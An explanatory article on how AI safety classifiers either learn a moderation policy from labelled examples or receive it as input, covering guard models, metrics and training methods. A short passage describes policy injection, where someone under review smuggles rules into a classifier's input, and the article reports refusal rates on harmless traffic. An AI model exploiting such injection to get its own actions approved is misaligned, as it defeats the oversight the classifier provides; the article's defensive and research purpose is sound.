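# Should a Safety Classifier Be Given Its Policy or Trained on It?

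## What a safety classifier decides and where its policy is kept

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that decides whether a text, an image or a record of actions breaks a set of rules. The policy is the written form of these rules, with definitions and exceptions. The classifier's output, called the verdict, is often a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a score or the name of the broken rule. Companies use safety classifiers on social media platforms, chatbots and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

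A policy can be a long document. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderation policies of four platforms run to about 3,000 words for Bluesky, 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta. Bare definitions of the labels make up only 7% of Meta's text, while details about enforcement make up four fifths. Some developers use the policy to label training data and then run the classifier without it, while others include the policy text in the classifier's input every time.

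### Where the classifier sits

A chatbot's safety classifier can check the user's message and the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, does both. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treat these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives criminal advice, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* accordingly gives developers two prompts. They must leave out the reply when checking the user's message, but include both when checking the reply, because the message supplies context.

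On a platform, the item is a post. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's moderation service divides its nine main labels between software and human moderators. Software from the company Hive applies six, including nudity, graphic media and self-harm, and human moderators apply the other three: rude, intolerance and threat. Larger platforms often use a classifier's score to determine whether software acts on a post automatically or a human reviews it, as in the pipelines that *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes.

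With an agent, the classifier judges either a single action or a whole record of requests, tool calls and results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier evaluates each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck reports in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that auto mode is now the default setting.

The operator decides what happens after the verdict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, lists the usual responses: blocking or changing the reply, ending the session, passing the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement. The harm a mistake does depends on the response. A false alarm that only adds a post to a reviewer's queue wastes a few seconds of someone's time, whereas one that ends a session cuts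 a customer off from the service.

### Two functions, and a case in between

Write x for the item and y for the verdict. A fixed-policy classifier computes

y = f(x).

To train a classifier on a policy, a developer collects examples, has people label them according to the policy, and trains a model until its outputs match the labels. The policy is not in the model's input when it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". The model learns whatever the examples labelled unsafe have in common and whatever separates them from the rest. If the policy changes, the developer has to train the model again.

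A policy-conditioned classifier computes

y = f(x, P),

where P is the text of the policy. The developer sends P along with each item, and a revision of the rules is an edit to a document, with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. Other researchers use the same function with different letters. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, write P(y | r, x) for the probability of a compliance label y, given rules r and a dialogue x. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write v = J(π, τ), where a judge J turns a policy π and an agent's record τ into a verdict v. The classifier in Claude Code also takes its rules as prose. Anthropic advises customers to write them as they would describe their systems to a new engineer.

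Both designs depend on a policy, though the notation f(x) can make the fixed-policy classifier look as if it has none. Its policy is P₀, the one the labellers followed, which a fuller notation would show as a subscript on f. The designs differ in when the policy is introduced and in whether anyone can change it afterwards without further training.

Many guard models fall in between. Their input includes a list of harm categories, so they look policy-conditioned, but their developers trained them on one particular list. Llama Guard is the standard example. Its prompt has four parts: the guidelines, the type of check, the conversation and the required output format. The guidelines are numbered categories, each with a plain description of what is and isn't acceptable. Inan and colleagues trained the model on six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances,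 self-harm, and criminal planning. A user can paste in a different list, and Meta provides a template for this.

Inan and colleagues varied the list of categories while training Llama Guard. In some examples they left out random categories that the item did not violate, and in others they left out every category it did violate and changed its label to "safe". This gives the model a reason to depend on which categories are listed, but no practice with changed definitions, since the descriptions stayed the same. Llama Guard used with its own list therefore amounts to a fixed-policy classifier whose categories can be turned on or off. A user who supplies a different list is relying on the underlying model's general language ability.

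Some classifiers fall between having a built-in policy and taking one in the prompt. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared eleven moderation systems and classified six as having pre-defined policies and three as taking the policy in the prompt. They gave Llama Guard 4 a separate label, "zero-/few-shot promptable", meaning that a user can describe new categories in the prompt, with or without a few examples. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that comes closer to full policy-conditioning. The model has a built-in taxonomy of more than 80 risk types, which an operator can use whole, narrow, widen or replace with new rules at runtime.

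*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, stores the policy as a library of past decisions instead of in the weights or a rulebook. One model reduces a new post to a structured summary with key quotations, and a search finds the most similar past cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is, the post goes to a human. To change the policy, a moderator relabels cases, adds new ones or changes the similarity threshold. Majumdar and colleagues contrast civil law, which works from codified rules, with common law, which works from earlier rulings, and a case library is closer to common law. The library is still an input that someone can edit, so it shares the main advantage of f(x, P), but nobody can learn the policy from it by reading a single page.

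### The same message on two sites

Suppose a medical site and a gaming forum want to share one classifier. The medical site's policy bans sexually explicit material but allows questions about anatomy. The forum has many young members, and its policy bans any talk of sexual organs as well as tips for cheating in online games. Both sites receive the same two messages.

| Message | Medical site | Gaming forum |
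|---|---|---|
| "Why does one testicle hang lower than the other?" | Permitted (anatomy exception) | Violation (talk of sexual organs) |
| "Run this script and the game will aim for you." | Permitted (no rule covers it) | Violation (cheating tip) |

A classifier of the form f(x) takes only the message as input, so it returns the same verdict for the anatomy question under either policy. "Permitted" is wrong on the forum, and "violation" is wrong on the medical site. Its verdict on the cheating tip is also wrong under one of the two policies. Because the correct label depends on both the message and the policy, any such classifier gets exactly two of the four cells right, regardless of the model's size or the quality of its training data.

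More generally, suppose two sites receive the same mix of items and their policies disagree on a share d of them. A shared f(x) is wrong at exactly one of the two sites on each disputed item, so its error rate, averaged over the sites, is at least d/2. If the policies disagree on 10% of items, the average error is at least 5%.

Such disagreements are easy to find outside invented examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, contrasts a medical policy that permits nudity in medical or educational contexts with a family policy that blocks it everywhere. Verdicts on agents' actions can depend on even finer differences between policies. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed tool call can violate a rule against attempting an operation but comply with a rule against completing it. According to Anthropic, the classifier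 in Claude Code blocks an upload to a company's own cloud storage until somebody lists that storage as trusted, so the right verdict on the same command can depend on one line of prose.

A single platform that revises its rules is in the same position over time as two platforms with different rules. In Lu and colleagues' test set of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, a policy change gave 10,000 of them a different label.

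A fixed-policy design can avoid this problem by training one classifier per site. Platforms often do this, according to earlier research that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite. The operator then selects a policy by choosing which weights to load. Each classifier can be right by its own site's rules, but the operator pays for a labelled dataset and a training run for each site, and again whenever the rules change. The argument from the table therefore only rules out sharing one f(x) between policies that disagree. It does not count against a fixed-policy classifier that serves one site with stable rules, or that covers material that every customer bans, where d is close to zero.

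It also does not prove that a policy-conditioned classifier will do better. Such a classifier, f(x, P), can fill in all four cells correctly, but its output may barely change when P does.

### Counting the errors

A few standard measures recur in the research. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 items violate a policy, and a classifier flags 25 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
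| Violations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Permitted items | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only its highest-scoring item.

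Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 85% here, but a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 80%. Accuracy is even more misleading in real traffic, where violations are rarer. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts by hand and found that only 2.7% were unsafe, so flagging nothing would have been correct 97.3% of the time.

Many classifiers produce a score before a verdict. Llama Guard answers in text that begins with either "safe" or "unsafe". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version, explains that the probability of this first word serves as the score. The operator picks a threshold and treats every item above it as a violation. Suppose the operator of the made-up classifier raises the threshold, so that it flags 12 items and 10 of them are violations. Precision rises to 0.83, recall falls to 0.50 and F1 falls to about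 0.63. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The batch contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the violation scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC means some threshold separates the two groups fairly well, but an operator still has to find it.

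All of these numbers depend on a policy, because somebody had to apply one to decide which 20 items were violations. A classifier that flags both messages from the two-site example has perfect precision and recall on the gaming forum but zero precision on the medical site.

### What a supplied policy leaves open

The two-site example shows that f(x, P) can be right where f(x) cannot, but whether supplying the policy improves adaptation has to be measured. A real model might apply an unfamiliar policy so badly that an operator would do better to retrain a fixed-policy classifier, or even to keep an outdated one.

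A classifier can score well on a new policy without using its text. Most policies overlap heavily with common ideas of what is harmful, so a model that returned the conventional verdict regardless of the policy would be right much of the time. To check whether the verdict depends on the text, a tester has to keep the item the same, remove or reverse the rule that decides it, and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

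A language model receives P and x as one stretch of text, and the person whose conduct is under review may have written x. This allows policy injection, in which the classifier treats text from someone without authority over the rules as policy. Feng and colleagues put the trusted policy in the system instruction and the agent's record in a separate region marked as untrusted. Anthropic's classifier does not accept auto-mode rules from settings files inside a project's own folder, because anyone who supplied the project's code could otherwise add rules that permit their own actions. A fixed-policy classifier has no policy in its input for an attacker to imitate, although an attacker can still look for wordings of x that its training did not cover.

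## Classifiers that learn the policy from labelled examples

Developers of a fixed-policy classifier must turn a written policy into labelled examples before training it. OpenAI says it trained its traditional classifiers on thousands of hand-picked examples. Some newer classifiers use far more. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard, its family of open guard models, on about 1.19 million examples and documented the steps in detail.

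### From policy to threshold

The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation, each with a short definition. The team divided the categories into narrower topics, collected sample messages for each, and used language models to write more. Some came in pairs with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Without such pairs, a classifier might learn that the word "make" is a warning sign. Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team generated those with base models, which lack that training.

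People labelled part of the data. For the rest, the team wrote labelling instructions, gave them to several larger Qwen models and combined the models' votes. The combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. The labelling models act as policy-conditioned classifiers, and the much smaller Qwen3Guard learns to reproduce their verdicts, including their mistakes, some of which an F1 of 0.9 allows. A second round of labelling, with help from a larger model, raised Qwen3Guard's average F1 by about 0.01 or less.

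Training then adjusts Qwen3Guard's weights so that its outputs match these labels, and does not check why the model chose a label. Qwen3Guard's prompt contains its categories, as Llama Guard's does, but all its training labels come from this one policy.

The last step is to choose a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, set thresholds at which its classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method fixes the refusal rate first, and recall is whatever the resulting threshold gives.

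### When one rule changes

Suppose the gaming forum from the earlier example has its own fixed-policy classifier and decides to permit questions about anatomy while still banning explicit sexual posts. Staff can rewrite the rule in a minute, but the classifier will keep flagging these questions until they redo most of the pipeline.

They first have to find the training examples that only the old rule made violations. If each label records which rule was broken, they can search for the candidates. If the examples are labelled only "unsafe", somebody has to reread every unsafe one. A post that mentions anatomy and also insults another user must stay unsafe because it still breaks another rule. In a training set the size of Qwen3Guard's, a rule that affects 2% of the examples affects about 24,000. The share can be much higher. The policy change that Lu and colleagues studied altered a fifth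 of the labels in their test set.

Relabelling old examples may not be enough. The new rule distinguishes curious questions from explicit remarks, and under the old rule nobody had a reason to collect posts near that boundary. After adding some, the staff retrain the classifier, choose a new threshold because the scores have shifted, and measure the errors. They also need to relabel the test set, or a classifier that applies the new rule correctly will appear to have got worse. Automatic labelling reduces the work, since a developer can edit the instructions and run the labelling models again, but the classifier still has to be retrained and tested.

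### Equally accurate, different verdicts

Retraining can also change verdicts unrelated to the new rule. A finite set of labels is compatible with many boundaries between permitted and forbidden content, and small chance differences in training determine which one a model learns. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several classifiers are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual items.

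In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a leading public classifier. At least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts on 34% of the test items. With a second model, a different training set and 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

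The 34% depends on the number of versions, because each additional version is another chance for disagreement. An operator normally runs one classifier and later replaces it with another, so the rate at which two randomly chosen versions disagree is more relevant. That rate averaged 8.3% for the first model, so a forum that retrained such a classifier on the same labels with a new seed could expect about 83 of every 1,000 verdicts to change.

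Versions of a good modern classifier should disagree less than this. Gomez and colleagues chose difficult test sets, and the public classifier they used as a reference reached 83% accuracy on one of them but only 58% to 68% on the other three. Higher accuracy limits disagreement, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of items can disagree on at most 4%. But even on the test set with 83% accuracy, two versions disagreed on 6.8% of items.

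Model versions were more likely to disagree on sentences that had divided the human labellers, even though the training data did not show where people had disagreed. But they also gave conflicting verdicts on sentences that every labeller had judged alike. Versions conflicted on 35% of items attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues compare the situation to a judge flipping a coin, because no rule explains why one version removes a post and another leaves it up.

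Policy-conditioned classifiers are also trained, so this result applies to them. However, their operators can change a rule without replacing the model, although the edit may have side effects of its own.

### Asking about facts or about rules

A single label doesn't show how much the labellers disagreed. If three out of five people consider a post a threat, a majority vote labels it "unsafe", just as it would if all five did. Labels also depend on the question the developer asked the labellers, and a seemingly harmless change to the question can change the labels.

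In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts per code, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, participants did not see the code and only said whether each feature was present. If a participant saw any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that participant. In the normative condition, participants read the code and said whether the item broke it.

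People were more willing to say that a forbidden feature was present than that the item broke the rule forbidding it, although logically the two methods should give the same result. For a typical item, the share of participants whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Telling participants in the descriptive condition about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" could harm somebody.

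Models trained on the descriptive labels were harsher too, flagging more items that people applying the rule had let pass. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. The effect on the labels was much weaker for forum comments, the setting closest to content moderation, where the two conditions differed significantly on 3.5% of individual items, compared with 37.8% for meals. Even so, a small model for comments gained 5.5% in accuracy from normative labels, while switching to a larger model gained only 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, however.

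The finding counts against training a classifier to detect features such as nudity or insults and letting each operator write a few lines of code specifying which ones to ban. Operators could then change their rules without new labels, but the feature labels would come from people who were not judging violations, and the system would probably be stricter than the same people applying the rule. Public datasets carry a similar risk if their labellers answered a question about toxicity and a platform uses the answers to enforce its own rules. Balagopalan and colleagues advise developers to disclose the question they asked labellers, and users to test a model on normative labels from their own setting.

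### Category lists and strictness settings

Meta's later versions of Llama Guard kept the category list, which operators can shorten without new labels. The Qwen Team tested two of these versions on seven sets of English user messages. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 0.79, and the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.76. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, also reports a higher score for Llama Guard 3 in a multilingual comparison, 0.75 against 0.63.

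The averages combine very uneven results. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.995 on one of the seven English sets and 0.54 on another. Some of this variation reflects policy more than skill, because each test set's builders applied their own rules. On the Qwen Team's in-house test of politically sensitive Chinese messages, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.20 and the largest Qwen3Guard scored up to 0.89. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for this subject, covering false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from different rules about what to ban.

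Qwen3Guard handles such disagreements with a third verdict, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining the classifier. The data contained few borderline examples, so the Qwen Team needed a way to label more. They had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a classifier more permissive. They split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the opposite half, and items on which the two disagreed became "controversial".

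Changing the mix of training examples changes what a classifier permits, even if every label stays the same. This method is based on that observation, which is a problem for fixed-policy classifiers in general because nobody could detect the change by reading the written policy.

The choice of mode matters a great deal on some test sets, as the F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard on English user messages show:

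| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Aegis | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Average of all seven sets | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 0.90, but this uses the better mode for each test set. When the same mode is used for every test set, the average is 0.86 with either mode, compared with 0.87 for PolyGuard, a guard model without a mode setting. The third verdict therefore helps operators who can tell which mode suits their policy, either from its text or from their own labelled examples.

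Qwen3Guard also labels each unsafe item with a category, so an operator could be strict about violence and loose about copyright. But the operator cannot configure it to enforce a rule outside its nine categories, such as a support forum's ban on off-topic posts.

### Rules that generate the training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The constitution names harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model trained to be helpful, but not trained to refuse requests, writes requests in these categories and both harmful and harmless replies. Other models translate and rephrase the texts, and the researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations. They then train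 one classifier on requests and another on replies. After every token (a word or part of a word), the reply classifier scores how likely the full reply is to be harmful, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

People write and edit the constitution, and the pipeline generates examples from it and trains the classifier on them. The classifier then runs on its trained weights alone, without the text. To change a rule, a developer edits the constitution and runs the pipeline again, without labelling new examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues tested prototype classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained improved classifiers on a new constitution about chemical weapons. The constitution makes the intended behaviour easy to inspect. However, if the model that writes the examples misunderstands a rule, the classifier will learn the mistake,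 and reading the constitution won't reveal it.

Anthropic's researchers first tried prompted classifiers, which work from instructions without special training. They preferred trained classifiers because training let them correct weaknesses systematically and because a specialised model can need much less computing power.

The 2025 system refused more than 95% of a held-out set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

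The 2026 successor needs far less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that it adds only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's classifiers did, partly because a lightweight first check passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. The researchers contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own side-by-side comparison the previous generation refuses only 0.073%, so the reduction there is about a third, from 730 refusals per million queries to 500. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the number of harmless queries refused is lower still. Protection did not suffer. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, though a single case is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

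### A definition set largely by law

The need to retrain matters least when the policy hardly ever changes. Child sexual abuse material is perhaps the clearest example. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing it is a crime in most places. The law therefore settles most of the definition, and no legitimate platform wants a policy that permits it. Countries differ on some cases, such as drawings, but one shared classifier can serve nearly everyone. The same laws prevent most companies from collecting their own training images.

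OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for such images in November, with a model card describing its data, performance and limitations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of this material, gave OpenAI controlled access to images from past cases for training and testing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would therefore be about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52). At fal, an early user, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

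With higher precision, fewer of the images a classifier flags are false alarms, which helps the human reviewers who check them as well as the people whose images are flagged. ROOST, which makes open safety tools, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged material and report it to the National Center.

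A fixed policy also makes error rates easier to measure. The developer can test the classifier once on a large labelled set, and the results remain useful to every customer until the model or the kind of images changes. A policy-conditioned classifier has a different error rate for each policy, and many operators lack the labelled examples to measure theirs. Large labelled sets can also improve accuracy. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-conditioned model.

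OpenAI also found a serious fault in its image classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether theirs do better. The legal definition applies equally to all of these children, so the cause probably lies in the training examples or in what the model learned from them. Rewording the policy would not help, and OpenAI would probably need different training data, which it depends on other organisations to provide.

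## How a classifier is trained to follow a policy it is given

A policy-conditioned classifier also learns from labelled examples, but each example contains a policy, an item, and the correct verdict on that item under that policy. The developer wants the model to learn to apply written rules, including rules that never appeared in training. Putting the policy in the input does not guarantee this, because a model can often predict the right verdict from the item alone.

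### Rows that make the policy matter

Suppose the medical site and the gaming forum from the earlier example pool their data to train one classifier, and start with four rows.

| Policy | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Medical site | "Why does one testicle hang lower than the other?" | Permitted |
| Medical site | A sexually explicit story | Violation |
| Gaming forum | "Run this script and the game will aim for you." | Violation |
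| Gaming forum | "Which graphics card should I buy?" | Permitted |

Each label is correct under the policy beside it, but a model can get all four right without using the policies. It can learn instead that explicit stories and cheating scripts are bad and that questions about anatomy and graphics cards are fine. Training changes a model's weights only where that improves its predictions, and using the policies would not improve these. The finished classifier would therefore also permit the anatomy question on the forum.

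A training set with a million rows would have the same flaw if each message had only one label. *SingGuard* cites *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) as evidence that image classifiers trained under one policy overfit to its rules and perform worse when the rules change.

The two sites can fix their dataset by adding two rows that repeat old messages under the other site's policy, so they don't need to collect new messages.

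| Policy | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming forum | "Why does one testicle hang lower than the other?" | Violation |
| Medical site | "Run this script and the game will aim for you." | Permitted |

A model that ignores the policy now gets one row wrong for each of these two messages, so it gets at most four of the six rows right.

### The training objective

Developers usually train such a model to maximise

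(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | Pᵢ, xᵢ).

Here N is the number of rows, and Pᵢ, xᵢ and yᵢ are the policy, item and correct verdict in row i. The term p(yᵢ | Pᵢ, xᵢ) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to the correct verdict given the policy and item. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.99 for the correct verdict contributes −0.01 to the sum, 0.5 contributes −0.69, and 0.01 contributes −4.6. Researchers often flip the sign and minimise the result, which they call a loss.

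The loss shows how much a model gains by using the policy. On the original four rows, a model that ignores the policy can reach a loss of nearly zero. On the six rows, such a model does best by giving each verdict a probability of 0.5 for the two disputed messages. Its loss is then 0.69 on each of four rows and almost zero on the other two, an average of 0.46. A model that uses the policy can still approach zero, so training now pushes the weights toward using the policy.

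The strength of the push depends on how evenly the labels conflict. If a share q of the policies paired with a message ban it, a model that ignores the policy has an average loss on that message of at least

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

This comes to 0.69 when q is 50%, 0.33 when it is 10%, and 0.06 when it is 1%. A few contradictory rows in a large conventional dataset therefore do little to train the model to use the policy. Developers need many such rows, with messages that the policies label differently.

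### Other shortcuts

With only two policies, a model can label all six rows correctly by relying on the site's name. It would learn what each site bans from the labels, so editing the text of the rules would not change its output. Developers therefore train on many policies and vary how they present them. *LPG* (2026), which introduces another guard model, describes pairing every training example with a newly sampled list of policies, so that almost no list repeats across about 40,000 examples. In 30% of cases, the list also includes one or two policies written for a different dataset and phrased differently.

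While training their image classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues changed the rules' labels and shuffled their order, which stops a model from relying on a rule's position. This raised the average F1 of the larger, 7-billion-parameter version from 65.7% to 72.9%. The same model was also tested on pairs of policies absent from training, where one policy bans an image and the other permits it. The rate at which it judged the image correctly under both policies fell by 9.7 percentage points, so shuffling didn't teach the model what the rules mean.

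A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the item. If most training rows with a strict policy are labelled "violation", the model can guess the verdict from the policy's strictness alone. The training data for AdaGuard, a guard model for AI agents from Feng and colleagues, addresses both problems. Some rows keep the agent's record the same but change a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy the same but change the record, so that the agent has or lacks authorisation, or refuses a request instead of carrying it out. A third set reorders or renames the rules, or adds rules that the agent did not break. These changes don't alter the correct verdict, so they teach the model what to disregard.

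AdaGuard writes an analysis before naming the broken rules, and the training objective counts every token of the answer. The verdict is only a few tokens long, so the analysis could easily outweigh it. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the verdict tokens four times the weight.

### CoPE and contradictory policies

In December 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues, most of them from the company Zentropi or Stanford University, released CoPE-A-9B, a text classifier trained almost entirely on contradictory rows. They trained a small set of additional weights on top of Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google. CoPE takes a policy and a post and outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

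Its training policies cover seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which here means rudeness to other people in a conversation. Each policy defines its subject, lists violations and exceptions, and gives borderline examples. For each area, the team wrote a policy of medium strictness, then added or removed bans and exceptions to make two stricter policies and two more permissive ones. Each of these five levels is worded differently. In some areas, the team also made three to five small variants of each level, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. Such an area has roughly 15 to 25 policies, and the same posts are labelled under each.

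The large and small changes guard against different shortcuts. Many posts change label between a permissive and a strict policy, so a model gains little from relying on general ideas about what is offensive. But those policies also differ in wording, and a model could learn to recognise each one by its style. The small variants make this harder, because two almost identical policies can give the same post opposite labels.

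Contradictory rows only help if the labels follow from the policies. If a policy bans "offensive content" without defining it, the labels will reflect what the labellers found offensive, and the model can learn their judgments instead of learning to apply the policy's text. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore excluded rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and devised binocular labelling, a procedure for finding unclear passages in a policy.

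The team first wrote a policy by hand and had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. The team accepted the labels that matched, and people resolved the rest by reading each post and choosing the label more faithful to the original policy. The team then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. Finally, people made a last round of corrections.

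This saved a lot of work because people only had to look at a small share of the posts. It also means that the 0.9 bar measures how consistently one tool applies two wordings, although the paper elsewhere describes it as agreement between human readers. If SafetyKit misunderstood a rule in the same way under both wordings, the labels agreed and nobody checked them.

For testing, the team held back a random set of posts and a random set of policy variants. They also used Ethos, a public hate speech dataset that other researchers had labelled. The table gives F1 scores in percent for CoPE, OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, and two guard models with fixed taxonomies, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. A dash means the paper gives no score for that model in that area.

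| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE is far smaller than GPT-4o but matches or beats it on every test, although OpenAI had already released stronger models by then. Part of the difference comes from how readily each model flags a post. On the team's hate speech test, 97% of the posts GPT-4o flagged were violations, but it caught only 78% of all violations. For CoPE, the figures were 89% and 93%. On harassment, every post GPT-4o flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of them, so it must have used a much narrower definition of harassment than the labels did. Harassment was also CoPE's weakest area, and Chakrabarti and colleagues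 could not tell whether it is harder to judge or their labels were inconsistent.

The result on Ethos deserves the most attention because its labels came from outside the team. CoPE beats ShieldGemma by 2 points on Ethos and by 11 on the team's own hate speech test. The lead is probably smaller on Ethos partly because that dataset uses one fairly conventional definition of hate speech, which suits a classifier with a fixed taxonomy, whereas the policy varies in the internal test. Another reason is that the same procedure produced CoPE's training labels and the internal test labels, so CoPE could have learned patterns specific to that procedure as well as the policies. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

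The held-out policies also closely resemble the training policies. They cover the same seven areas in the same format, and often fall between two policies used in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect CoPE to handle any position between the extremes it was trained on, and their results support this for the areas they report, but a forum's rule against cheating tips would differ much more from the training policies. They also did not train a comparison model on the same posts without the contradictions, so their experiment shows that the method works as a whole, but not how much the contradictions, its main component, contribute.

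### When contradictory rows were not enough

Song and colleagues did test this ingredient separately. Their objection to the usual objective is that it scores each row on its own. It rewards the model for being right about an image under a family policy and again for being right about it under a medical policy, but it never compares the two answers. They therefore added a second stage of training with matched pairs, in which the image stays the same and only the policy changes. Each pair adds a penalty of

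max(0, m − [s(P_block, x) − s(P_permit, x)]).

Here, s is the model's score for "violation", P_block is a policy that bans image x, and P_permit is one that allows it. The penalty is zero only when the score under P_block exceeds the score under P_permit by at least the margin m. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both, so its penalty is always m.

After the first stage, the larger PolicyShiftGuard had an average F1 of 72.9%. The second stage raised this to 76.9%, but training on the same kind of data without the pair penalty lowered it to 59.2%. The smaller model went from 65.8% to 66.7% with the penalty and to 56.1% without it. Ordinary training on more contradictory examples therefore lowered both models' scores below their first-stage levels.

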